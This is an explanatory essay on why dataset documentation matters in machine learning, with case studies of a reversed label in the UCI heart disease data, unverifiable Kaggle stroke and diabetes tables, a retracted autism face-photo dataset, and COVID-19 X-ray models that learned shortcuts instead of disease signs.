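# Why dataset documentation matters: generalisation failures and ethical harms in machine learning

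## What dataset documentation is and what is claimed for it

Dataset documentation is a written record of why people made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and who may use it and for what. Before 2018, machine learning, the branch of computing in which software works out its own rules from examples, had no standard form for such a record. That year several groups of researchers, at places including Google, Microsoft and the University of Washington, each proposed one. Some laws now require a version of this documentation.

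The case for dataset documentation is both scientific and ethical. The scientific argument is that models fail on data unlike their training data, and users cannot predict these failures if nobody recorded what the training data was. The ethical argument concerns the people whose photographs, records or writing are in a dataset, the workers who labelled it, and anyone the model is later used to judge. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, warn against conflating the two arguments, because a system can answer accurately on a test and still do harm.

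### How a model depends on its data

A dataset is a collection of examples, or instances. Ciston (2025), in a field guide for people who work with datasets, gives the example of software that must tell dogs from cats. One instance is a photograph of a dog together with the label "dog", which is the answer the model should learn to give. People usually supply the labels, using their own judgement, so Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) use the term "target labels" instead of the common phrase "ground truth" in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on datasets.

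Developers split the examples into a training set, which they use to build the model, and a test set, which they use only once the model is finished. Ciston compares the training set to a student's study guide and the test set to the final exam. During training, a program adjusts the millions or billions of numbers in a formula until the formula's outputs match the labels. The finished formula is the model. It reproduces whatever pattern links the examples to their labels, relevant or not. If every dog in the training photographs stood on grass, a model that responds to grass will do well on them, and on the test set too if the test photographs came from the same place.

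A test score describes a model and a dataset together. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, a claim that image classifiers are 95% accurate has no scientific meaning unless the dataset is specified, because accuracy is so sensitive to the choice of data. Generalisation is how well a model performs on data other than the data used to develop it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to in use.

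The shift can be as plain as a change in proportions. Take a model that is right 95% of the time on people in group A and 65% of the time on people in group B. If group A makes up 90% of the test set, the model scores

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 65% = 92%.

If the two groups are equal in size, it scores

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 65% = 80%.

The same model's score falls by three points for every ten-point fall in group A's share, down to 65% where everyone belongs to group B. If a hospital buys the model because of its 92% score, but its patients are split evenly between the two groups, the model will be wrong for one patient in five instead of about one in twelve.

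The model also has a problem without any shift. When nine in ten people belong to group A, it scores 92%, as advertised, but it errs on 35% of group B and 5% of group A. Someone who looks only at the overall score can't see this difference.

### What a datasheet asks

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed their idea from electronics. A capacitor comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, and they wanted every dataset to come with one too. They circulated a first draft in March 2018 and spent about a year refining the questions, partly by trying them on product teams at two large American technology companies. The list runs to some fifty questions in seven groups. One from each, in paraphrase:

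| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | Does the dataset identify subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large is each? |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent to its collection and use? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the cleaned version? |
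| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Do third parties hold rights that restrict the data? |
| Maintenance | Is there an erratum? |

An early version of the datasheet questions had a separate group on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid it, so Gebru and colleagues spread those questions among the other groups. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, and they oppose automating the answers because much of the purpose is to make creators think. Another reason, given on Microsoft's *Data Documentation* page, is that much of what a datasheet should contain is known only to the creators, and they forget it.

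In the worked example, an honest answer to the composition question about subpopulations would have warned the hospital. The answer would be "group A 90%, group B 10%", and a hospital with an even mix would know that the 92% did not describe its own patients, but not how far off it was. The score and the split are consistent with a model that is right about everyone in group A and 20% of group B, which would score 60% on an even mix, and with one that is right about 91% of group A and everyone in group B, which would score 96%. *Datasheets for Healthcare AI* (2025) tries to reduce this uncertainty with a form that requires creators to give the distribution and explain how it could bias a model.

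Dataset creators sometimes have to leave an entry in the documentation blank. Gebru and colleagues admit that creators often have no demographic information about the people in their data, especially when they took it from the web. A blank is still useful if the creators explain it. Readers consulted for *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) wanted to know whether a missing fact was secret or unknown, and thought such gaps were as important to a decision as the facts.

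Three other forms overlap with the datasheet:

- A data statement, Bender and Friedman's form, covers speech and text, and records whose language it is: the dialect, and the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of both the speakers and the annotators (the people who attach the labels).
- A data card, the form that Pushkarna and colleagues devised at Google, is a structured summary of a dataset for a mixed readership, including reviewers who may never use the data themselves.
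- A model card, which comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, describes the trained model instead of the data and breaks its test results down by group.

So the hospital would find the 90:10 split in the datasheet and the 65% in the model card, if the developer had filled in the card. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, reports that their evaluation sections are often missing or incomplete.

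### From a missing fact to a failure

The argument behind all these forms is that leaving a fact about the data unrecorded can lead somebody to use the data where that fact matters, resulting in a failure or a harm. Sambasivan and colleagues called such sequences "data cascades". *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, extends the concern to synthetic data and to models that judge other models' output.

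Bender and Friedman illustrate the chain with an invented case. An American university hospital in the Upper Midwest helps to build DiseaseAlert, a system that scans Twitter for signs of infectious disease, which improves patient outcomes. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, then installs the system to scan local posts, but it leads physicians to order unnecessary tests and gives a poor picture of local health. After much searching, the developers trace the problem to a third-party component that filters out posts that are not in English. The component was trained on carefully edited American and British text, so it misclassifies most of the relevant Abuja posts as non-English and discards them before the rest of the system can process them. Its documentation did not describe the training text.

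A record could break this chain in three ways, and each relies on a different person.

People documenting a dataset may notice a problem while writing. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams on 22 data cards, and report that the work led creators to ask why so many values in their data were unknown and to realise that their team needed to agree on what the words in its labels meant. Pushkarna and colleagues designed the tool and were describing its use at their own company, so their account shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

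Documentation may help users choose better. If every component had come with a data statement, staff in Abuja could have compared the training text with posts from their own city and asked for a replacement. This works only if users read the statement, know the local population and have an alternative.

Documentation may also help outsiders object to a system. Gebru and colleagues count policy makers, consumer advocates and the people represented in the data among the possible readers of a datasheet, and Mitchell and colleagues hope that people affected by a model could use its model card to seek a remedy. These uses require the company to share its documentation. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, stress that a firm may document a system completely without showing the documentation to anyone.

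### The main doubt

Documentation may describe a harm without preventing it. The standard example is TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech from the late 1980s that became one of the first shared benchmarks for speech recognition (a benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule, used to compare models). *Datasets* recounts that TIMIT's makers documented it thoroughly. They recorded that 578 of the 630 speakers were white and 26 were Black, that 70% were men, that most worked for Texas Instruments, and that people with foreign accents had been left out. Early speech recognition models still had marked racial and demographic biases. The chapter does not trace those biases to TIMIT model by model, but it does show that biases can persist in a field for years even when a dataset's skew is openly documented.

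*Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, raises the same doubt based on developers' incentives. It argues that disclosing a model's safeguards in its model card helps only if developers must have safeguards to release the model, and at present they can release models without any. Disclosure may even help offenders find weakly protected models.

There are also datasets that documentation cannot fix. Paullada and colleagues discuss a 2020 competition in which systems had to rank German students by IQ scores and grades, using only short texts the students had written. Even with a complete and accurate datasheet, the task would remain unsound. Gebru and colleagues accept that a datasheet does not prove that a dataset measures what it is supposed to measure, though it may contain enough information for a reader to see that the dataset does not.

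Those who proposed dataset documentation also concede that creators cannot foresee every use, that the work takes time, and that a candid answer can expose a company to legal risk. Bender and Friedman imagine a strict rule backfiring, with conferences rejecting papers from less established institutions over inadequate statements and researchers reusing old datasets because they can copy the statements. They also grant that nobody can test the benefits of data statements before people adopt them. Winecoff and Bogen have since collected 37 proposed forms of AI documentation, and only eight came with any empirical findings about their use. In the studies they found, the recurring obstacles were too little time, weak incentives, and staff who could not act on what they had written down.

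The best defence of documentation is that it is necessary for preventing failures and harms, though not enough on its own. Bender and Friedman compare it to computers that disabled people can use. Such computers do not make an employer hire anyone, but without them even a willing employer can do little. The comparison is fair, but it makes the claim much weaker. If documentation only makes prevention possible, a bad outcome that follows poor documentation does not show that the documentation was the cause.

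### Four questions for any case

To tell the two kinds of case apart, we need to ask what nobody recorded about the data, who relied on the data anyway, what happened as a result, and whether better documentation would have changed the outcome.

Dataset documentation can record a fact incorrectly, as it did for the UCI Heart Disease data, patient records that four medical centres collected in the 1980s and that students and researchers have used ever since. The documentation lists four codes for chest pain, from 1 for typical angina, the classic pain of heart disease, to 4 for no symptoms. Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, found that the order is backwards. At the three centres with usable raw records, 93–96% of patients with code 4 had all three defining features of typical angina. The documentation has contained this error since at least 1990.

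Many people relied on it, and copies that repeat the wrong names have spread across several hosting sites. Pattabhi sampled 150 search results for studies that explain their models' predictions on these data, and could read 124. Of the 32 that said whether a named type of chest pain indicated more or less disease, 22 got it wrong because of the documentation, and nine of those offered a medical reason why patients without pain should be sicker. None of the 124 identified the reversal. The audit found false clinical statements in published papers but did not look for harm to patients.

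A better record would almost certainly have made a difference to those 22 papers, since the error was in the record itself. It would also help language models, which read the category names as words. Given only age, sex and chest pain, three language models ranked patients much less accurately with the wrong names than with the right ones, though the difference was modest when they had all 13 measurements. It would have made almost no difference to conventional models, which use the codes and ignore the names. Their scores were essentially the same with either set of names, which is one reason the mistake lasted for more than thirty years.

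## Health datasets of unknown origin on Kaggle

The heart disease records came from four named medical centres, so Pattabhi could go back to the raw files and find the mistake. Two other tables of health data, one on stroke and one on diabetes, cannot be checked this way because their origin is unknown. Users uploaded them to Kaggle, a website where people publish datasets and compete to build the best model for a given dataset. Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, and the site had 28.5 million registered users by the end of 2025, according to *From PhysioNet to foundation models*.

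*Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) found 125 studies that used one of these tables to build a clinical prediction model, a formula that estimates the chance that a patient has or will develop a disease. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia, had come across the tables while looking for data for his thesis. He kept searching for their source but found no information, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*.

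### Two tables of supposed patients

Each row of the stroke table describes one supposed patient: sex, age, high blood pressure, heart disease, marriage, type of work, urban or rural home, average blood glucose, body mass index and smoking. The last column, the label, records whether the person had a stroke. A web page called *Stroke Data* reproduces part of the Kaggle description, which identifies the source only as "Confidential Source". The description says to use the data only for educational purposes, but in the next line the uploader asks anyone who uses it in research to credit the author.

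Gibson and his co-authors judged the two tables with an existing checklist. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) set out 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether they use older statistical methods or machine learning. They did so partly for safety, since poor reporting can hide flaws that would hurt patients if the model reached a clinic. They wrote the checklist for studies, but Gibson and colleagues applied its nine items on provenance, the traceable history of data, to the datasets themselves. According to ThePrint's *AI models to predict stroke, diabetes were built on unverifiable data* (2026), these items cover who collected the data, where, when and under what conditions, how they chose the patients, and whether anyone gave ethical approval. Both tables scored zero out of nine, QUT (2026) reported. Gary Collins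 helped to write both the checklist and the study, but that hardly matters here, because any assessor would find the same information missing.

The team also examined the numbers, because a missing source does not prove that the patients are invented. Retraction Watch reports two warning signs: very few missing values and thousands of duplicated patient observations. Real clinical tables have gaps because staff skip measurements, machines break and patients miss appointments. Two patients may share an age and a smoking habit, but they should seldom match in every column, so thousands of duplicates suggest that somebody copied or generated rows.

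Neither sign is conclusive. Coarse columns produce some coincidences, and an uploader may have deleted incomplete rows to be helpful. The stroke table also has a smoking category called "Unknown", so some of its gaps look like ordinary values. Gibson and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can verify either table, not that the tables are fake, and that nobody should use them to inform research or practice. The lack of verification is reason enough to avoid them, because a doctor needs positive grounds for trusting a model's prediction.

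Missing values are also an unreliable clue to a table's origin because they are easy to remove or fake. The uploader of one copy, the *Brain Stroke Prediction Dataset*, found 210 missing values in a single numeric column, filled them with predictions from a regression model, and published the completed table. The maker of the *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* used the language model GPT-4o to generate 50,000 records modelled on the Kaggle table, with some values deliberately left missing so that students could practise handling them. The maker labelled the records as artificial, but without that label a reader could have taken the gaps as a sign of real patients. Only a record of who collected the data, and where, can settle whether the data came from real patients.

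### From upload to clinic

The 125 studies had first authors in 32 countries. A preprint of the study, posted in February 2026, reported 124, and some press figures refer to that version. Many appeared with large publishers, including eleven in Springer Nature journals, eleven in MDPI's and nine in Elsevier's, by Retraction Watch's count. Gibson and Barnett blame the pressure to publish and the rankings and badges that Kaggle awards to people who upload popular datasets. Gibson also told reporters that collecting patient data takes a lot of time and money, which a ready-made table saves.

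Smut Clyde's harsher explanation, in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (2026), is that paper mills, businesses that manufacture research papers for sale, have taken over this kind of study. As evidence, he points to reference lists full of irrelevant citations. His post is a polemic with hand-picked examples, so it cannot show how many of the 125 came from paper mills. The incentives that Gibson and Barnett describe would be enough to explain most of them.

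Several papers stated an origin that the table did not provide. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, "prestigious healthcare organizations", or electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. These accounts cannot all be true of the same table, and Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of the authors were clearly lying. Some may have repeated a guess they had read elsewhere. Either way, these papers gave readers a false origin, which is worse than giving none. One paper acknowledged that the origin was unknown but still made clinical recommendations.

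The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made such recommendations.

Eighty-six review articles then cited the models. Barnett calls this a kind of laundering, because few readers of a review check the data behind each study in it. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, shows how this can happen, though it may not be among the 86. It lists ten studies that used Kaggle data alongside three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries, which makes Kaggle look like another clinical source.

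Developers built eleven of the models into tools for a computer or phone, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study came out. Caltech and the University of Southern California hold a medical device patent that cites one of the models. Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three models had reached clinical practice. These are probably the three that Retraction Watch describes: one that a hospital in Indonesia was going to use, one that had reportedly diagnosed a stroke, and one that its authors were deploying in a local heart clinic. In each case, the evidence is the authors' own account of their model. The team found no policy document that cited any of the studies.

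Nobody has shown that any of these models harmed a patient. Gibson and colleagues reasonably warn that poor predictions will deny some patients treatment they need and give others treatment they don't. Establishing whether this has happened would require knowing how many patients the models scored, whether doctors acted on the scores, and how often the scores were wrong.

A model trained on invented data may still make plausible predictions, which makes the problem harder to notice. Someone who invents a stroke table will probably give more strokes to the old than to the young, so a model trained on it will correctly rank an 80-year-old as at higher risk than a 30-year-old. The model's test score won't reveal the problem, because the test rows come from the same table as the training rows. Only external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a place or time not used to build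 it, could show whether the predictions hold for real people.

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, one author answered that the data were a commonly accepted resource because 25 other articles had used them. But those articles could not confirm one another, since they all relied on the same unverified table. *Scientific Reports* retracted the author's paper on 13 April 2026. The editors write in *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) that the authors could not provide further information about the data's origin or accuracy. All five authors disagreed with the retraction.

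The same journal published similar notices that spring on papers by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues (2026), Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), and Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues (2026). The first group split two to three over whether to accept the retraction, and Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi rejected theirs. According to QUT, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles by 10 July 2026. Gibson and Barnett had asked for an expression of concern, a formal warning that editors attach to a paper, on all 125.

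### The photographs of children

Unlike the stroke and diabetes tables, another Kaggle dataset had an honest description, but this did not prevent problems. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, uploaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces, half labelled autistic and half not. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications* reports that his description gave their source as "websites devoted to the subject of autism". He wanted people to use the photographs to train software to detect autism early.

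Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that she was horrified when she saw from the description how the dataset had been made. Nobody can confirm whether any of the children has an autism diagnosis without knowing who they are. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, and neither Bishop nor Gail Alvares, a researcher at the Kids Research Institute Australia, accepts that a face can replace that assessment. Alvares does regard a possible link between facial features and autism as a legitimate research question, because the face and brain develop at around the same time in the womb. Answering it would require a large set of photographs taken under controlled conditions, with consent and a confirmed diagnosis for each child.

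Piosenka's pictures vary in angle, lighting and expression, which would obscure any real difference between the two groups. The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to autism. *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*, published by Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at Springer Nature, said the comparison photographs came from across the internet. If the two halves of the dataset came from different kinds of website, a model could score well by detecting differences in photographic style.

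Consent is another problem, because putting a child's picture on a website about autism does not mean that a parent has agreed to its use in research. A Kaggle user made these points in a comment under the dataset. Piosenka replied that the images were public and asked what could be more ethical than promoting early detection and treatment. By May 2022, Kaggle had removed the dataset for breaking its terms of service. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link on Kaggle, and other users uploaded copies.

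At least 90 publications cite some version of the photographs, so dozens of research teams used a dataset whose maker had openly said he took the pictures from websites. Documentation may still be useful, because the teams could have gone wrong in different ways. Some probably never read the description, some may have worked from copies that lacked it, and others may have read it and seen nothing odd, since computer vision researchers have long built datasets from web pictures. In a *Retraction* (2025) in *PLOS One*, the editors report that a team studying emotion recognition had used Kaggle data in good faith, following what they took to be standard practice in AI, and had not known of any problem.

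These explanations call for different remedies, because a more prominent warning would help only the people who did not read the sentence, not those who read it and approved. Bishop reacted as she did because she knew how clinicians diagnose autism. A computer scientist who treats "autistic" as a label like "dog" could read the same sentence without alarm.

The description of the photographs did help outsiders, which is the third use of dataset documentation set out earlier. Critics could quote the uploader's own account of his method, whereas critics of the stroke table had to search it for duplicates and gaps, and still cannot say what it is. But although the photographs were uploaded in 2019, Springer Nature only began retracting papers in November 2025, after two separate investigations led its staff to the same dataset.

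The publisher then searched its catalogue and identified 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It decided to retract them all and to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the title, authors and retraction note. By March 2026 it had finished most of this work, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had issued expressions of concern on 25 articles, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. *PLOS One* retracted two papers in December 2025. The editors first republished one of them without the children's faces, then took it down a week later, according to the journal's other *Retraction* (2025).

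Further notices describe the dataset in nearly the same words without naming it. *Frontiers in Psychology* issued a *Retraction* (2026) on 4 May over the authors' objections. *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* issued a *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on robot-assisted therapy on 15 May, with the authors' agreement. *Healthcare Technology Letters* issued a *Retraction* (2026) on 17 August and redacted the children's pictures. If Springer Nature has completed its list, publishers have now retracted at least 43 works over these photographs, roughly half of the 90 or more that cite them.

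Researchers still use these datasets. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in June 2026, describes a model trained on 2,936 images from an "Autistic Children Facial Dataset", which appears from its size to be the same collection. The authors name some gaps in the documentation: the children's age, gender and ethnicity, the cameras and the lighting. They propose to address these gaps by testing the model on richer data in future.

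Strangers labelled identifiable children as autistic, circulated their faces and in some cases printed them in journals, with no record that any parent had agreed. This violated the children's privacy, even though no one has shown that any of these papers led to a child being misdiagnosed. Retraction removes the faces from the journals but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them, a problem that other face datasets share.

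### What copying removes

The photographs and the stroke table both spread through copies, and a copy often comes with less information than the original. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined how Kaggle and Hugging Face, another site for sharing datasets and models, host 30 heavily cited datasets, ten each of medical images, ordinary images and text. They found vague licences, duplicates, missing information about the data, and few permanent identifiers to distinguish versions.

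Documentation is lost through ordinary reuse. A hospital's original release contains the images, the diagnoses, a licence, and a table listing each patient's number, age, sex and perhaps the scanner used. Someone training a model needs only the images and diagnoses, so they upload only those. The next person downloads the reduced version and has no sign that anything is missing.

Losing the patient numbers does the most direct damage, because without them developers cannot reliably keep all of a patient's images together in either the training set or the test set. One person may have several skin lesions, or several chest X-rays taken over the years. If those images are split between the two sets, the model can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Duplicate images have the same effect. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the ISIC datasets, a widely used series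 of skin-lesion photographs. The analysis found overlaps between versions and the same cases in both training and test sets.

An invented example gives the size of the error. Suppose that 20% of the test images also appear in the training set, that the model remembers all of those correctly, and that it is right about 70% of images it has never seen. Its test score is

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 70% = 76%.

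The model would score 70% on a clinic's new patients. A developer who does not know about the copies will report 76% in good faith, although the six extra points come entirely from them.

Other losses are harder to measure. If severe cases came mostly from a cancer clinic and mild ones from a general hospital, a model may learn to recognise the clinic's scanner, and nobody can check for this once the hospital column is removed. Removing the sex column also prevents anyone from comparing results for men and women, because it is often impossible to recover such facts from a medical image.

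Some medical datasets have no licence for an uploader to pass on, because their creators never specified one. In the table that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compiled, five of the ten medical datasets had no specified licence at their original source, although three of those five came with separate terms of use or an agreement.

Copies can also look more authoritative than the original. In January 2026 somebody posted the *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) on Mendeley Data, a research data repository, with what appears to be the Kaggle stroke table's description. The new version has "clinical" in its name and a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code used to cite articles and data. In April Elzeki (2026), in *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction*, combined three Kaggle datasets, one of them on stroke, into 143,960 "patient records".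 A DOI helps readers find the exact version that a study used, but it is not evidence that the patients existed, and readers used to seeing DOIs on journal articles may well take it as a mark of quality.

Papers can misreport even a dataset with clear rules. Smut Clyde describes the retinal photographs that a group of American eye clinics supplied for a 2015 Kaggle competition. The rules allowed only contestants to use the photographs and forbade sharing them outside Kaggle. Jabbar and colleagues said in a 2022 article on diabetic eye disease that they had obtained this "public dataset" from Kaggle in 2021. But the sample images they printed matched figures from a 2012 study of patients in Saudi Arabia, and a 2024 correction credited that study.

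### Who should have checked

Kaggle holds uploaders responsible for describing their data. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on its community to report provenance, that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" there, and that the stroke and diabetes tables are meant for developing and comparing methods, not as evidence for medical decisions. The spokesperson added that neither table breaks the terms of service. When Gibson complained, a representative told him that Kaggle was working on better ways to highlight synthetic data, and that it was unclear what response he wanted. He has since said that the company disclaimed responsibility. The study's authors want both tables taken down.

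The defence has some merit, because students need practice data and invented patients are safer to use than real ones. But it holds only if users can tell which data are invented. The description of the stroke table refers to a confidential source, which suggests real patients whose hospital prefers not to be named. Kaggle cannot fairly expect users to treat a table as synthetic when the uploader never said it was.

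Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who co-wrote the TRIPOD+AI checklist, told Retraction Watch that repositories should improve their documentation because they cannot control what people do with data. Gibson and colleagues go further and want repositories and journals to require provenance reporting. Hugging Face provides a documentation template but does not require uploaders to complete it, and Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that many leave it almost empty. Of the platforms they discuss, only PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, consistently collects detailed documentation.

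A compulsory form still depends on honest answers. Researchers who traced one stroke table to Bangladesh, to volunteers and to McKinsey could easily have filled in a box marked "source". Somebody has to check the answers, which is expensive. Alan Katz of the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy told Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, that his centre employs full-time staff to validate new data before anyone can use them. Kaggle hosts more than 550,000 datasets on every subject and could not do the same for all of them without becoming a much smaller site. Elizabeth Green, who studies data integrity at the University of the West of England, also warns against locking data away, because open collections such as the skin-disease database DermAtlas help doctors recognise rare conditions.

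Journals have more leverage and need only require researchers to state where their data came from. Editors at *Scientific Reports* eventually asked this about the stroke papers, and the researchers could not tell them. Asking before publication would have stopped those papers, or at least forced the researchers to invent a source that a reviewer could check. This is the clearest sign that a required record would have changed the outcome, because a blank entry would have shown that the source was unknown.

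Reviewers could sometimes have found the problem by looking at the images. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* describes a system for detecting strokes from images of faces, trained partly on a Kaggle dataset called "droopy". The uploader said it contained 1,024 images of different patients. Barnett found that it included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie, several of them more than once. Many of the other pictures showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. The journal added a warning to the paper after Retraction Watch contacted it.

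Felix Ritchie, a colleague of Green's, would like a register of validated, ethically collected datasets, and would like journals to refuse papers based on any others. His rule would have kept out nearly everything described here. It would also keep out *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, an October 2026 paper that uses 1,000 records from a public repository and states that it is unclear whether the patients were real, partly real or invented. The paper uses the records only to compare methods. Kaggle's spokesperson defends this use, and it is reasonable as long as authors make no claims about patients, but most of the stroke and diabetes papers went further.

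## Hospital models that failed outside their own data

A model can also fail when its training data comes entirely from real patients at a known hospital. In 2020 and 2021, researchers found this with models for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, which research groups were publishing in large numbers, and with a sepsis alarm that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. Developers had reported high scores for both, but the scores fell when outsiders tested the software on other patients.

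### X-rays from two sources

In 2020, some countries did not have enough RT-PCR tests, the standard test for COVID-19, and research groups hoped that a model could detect the disease on chest X-rays instead. To train one, they needed X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. Hospitals had released large archives before the pandemic, so there were plenty of X-rays of people without the disease. Few were available of people who had it, so many groups used GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images from journal articles and websites.

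DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, identified six papers that had mixed sources in this way. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis. If the archive's X-rays and the journal images have different styles of lettering, a model can get every answer right by checking the lettering. A pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the task is called a shortcut. Like the grass in the dog photographs, the lettering also works as a shortcut on test images from the same sources, but it is useless in a real hospital, which prints the same lettering on everyone's X-ray.

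To see how much this mattered, DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets. Dataset I imitated the published papers. Dataset II came entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain, so they expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained a model on each and tested it twice, on unseen images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. Their measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. These are the results in the final version, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021:

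| Training data | Source of the negative X-rays | Source of the positive X-rays | AUC on its own dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | One American hospital (112,120 images) | Journal articles and websites (408 images) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | One hospital in Valencia (96,270 images) | Several hospitals in the same region (1,596 images) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first model's margin above 0.5 fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of about half. The second model's margin fell from 0.495 to 0.20, a loss of about 60%, although its data had appeared better.

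To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the picture or the letter that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Such maps are only suggestive, so the team also altered the images. In the published example, pasting the side marker from a positive X-ray onto a negative one raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. Only a handful of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture also raised the estimate, because the positive images tended to show the shoulders higher up.

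The team cropped every image to its central 75% to remove the markers and retrained the model, but it did no better on outside data. They thought this was probably because the images contained many shortcuts, so a model that lost one could use another. All ten model designs they tried, including three that other groups had made specially for COVID-19, lost much of their accuracy on outside images.

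The direction of the X-ray beam is one possible shortcut, and it shows why a shortcut learned from one dataset can fail on another. Radiographers can send the beam through the body from front to back or back to front. In Dataset I, the front-to-back view made up 40% of the negative archive and 26% of the collection that supplied the positive images. In Dataset II, the shares were about 5% and 58%. A model trained on Dataset I could treat the front-to-back view as a weak sign of health, while one trained on Dataset II could treat it as a strong sign of disease.

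Using better-matched data reduced the problem but did not remove it. A third dataset contained positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. It had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, but the model trained on it scored 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 for the Dataset II model. The new model's internal and external scores were also close to each other. Its saliency maps still showed some attention to areas outside the lungs.

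Even an external score can overstate how well a model detects disease. In both of the first two datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues found that a model can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray with high accuracy. Part of the 0.76 may therefore come from identifying which patients are male. The team judges from several experiments that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease, though none of the experiments measured that share directly.

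### Dozens of models, none of them usable

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) searched for every COVID-19 imaging model that appeared between January and early October 2020. After full-text reading, 319 papers remained, but the review excluded most of them because they did not describe their methods well enough to assess. Of the 215 deep-learning papers it rejected, 132 did not properly explain how the researchers had chosen the final model. These exclusions left 61 papers in the preprint and 62 in the version published in 2021, none of which contained a model fit for clinical use.

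The most common weakness was the choice of patients, which put 45 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias. In several, the patients with COVID-19 were adults and those without it were children. Michael Roberts explained in *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, a University of Cambridge news release, that such a model could only usefully tell children from adults. About half of the papers used public datasets. Roberts and colleagues point out that anybody could add images to these, so nobody could be sure that the patients labelled positive had COVID-19.

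Forty-seven of the 61 papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of these was mistaken because its "external" collection already included both training datasets. In its release, the University of Cambridge calls such collections "Frankenstein datasets", which grow and merge over time until researchers lose track of what is in them.

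Researchers still sometimes treat data from the same source as their training set as external. *Benchmarking knowledge distillation for lightweight pneumonia detection* (2026) describes a model trained on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of miniature X-rays, and reports an AUC of 0.95 on one "external" dataset and 0.75 on another. The first is a collection of children's X-rays from Guangzhou, China. PneumoniaMNIST was built from the same collection, so only the 0.75 comes from a different source.

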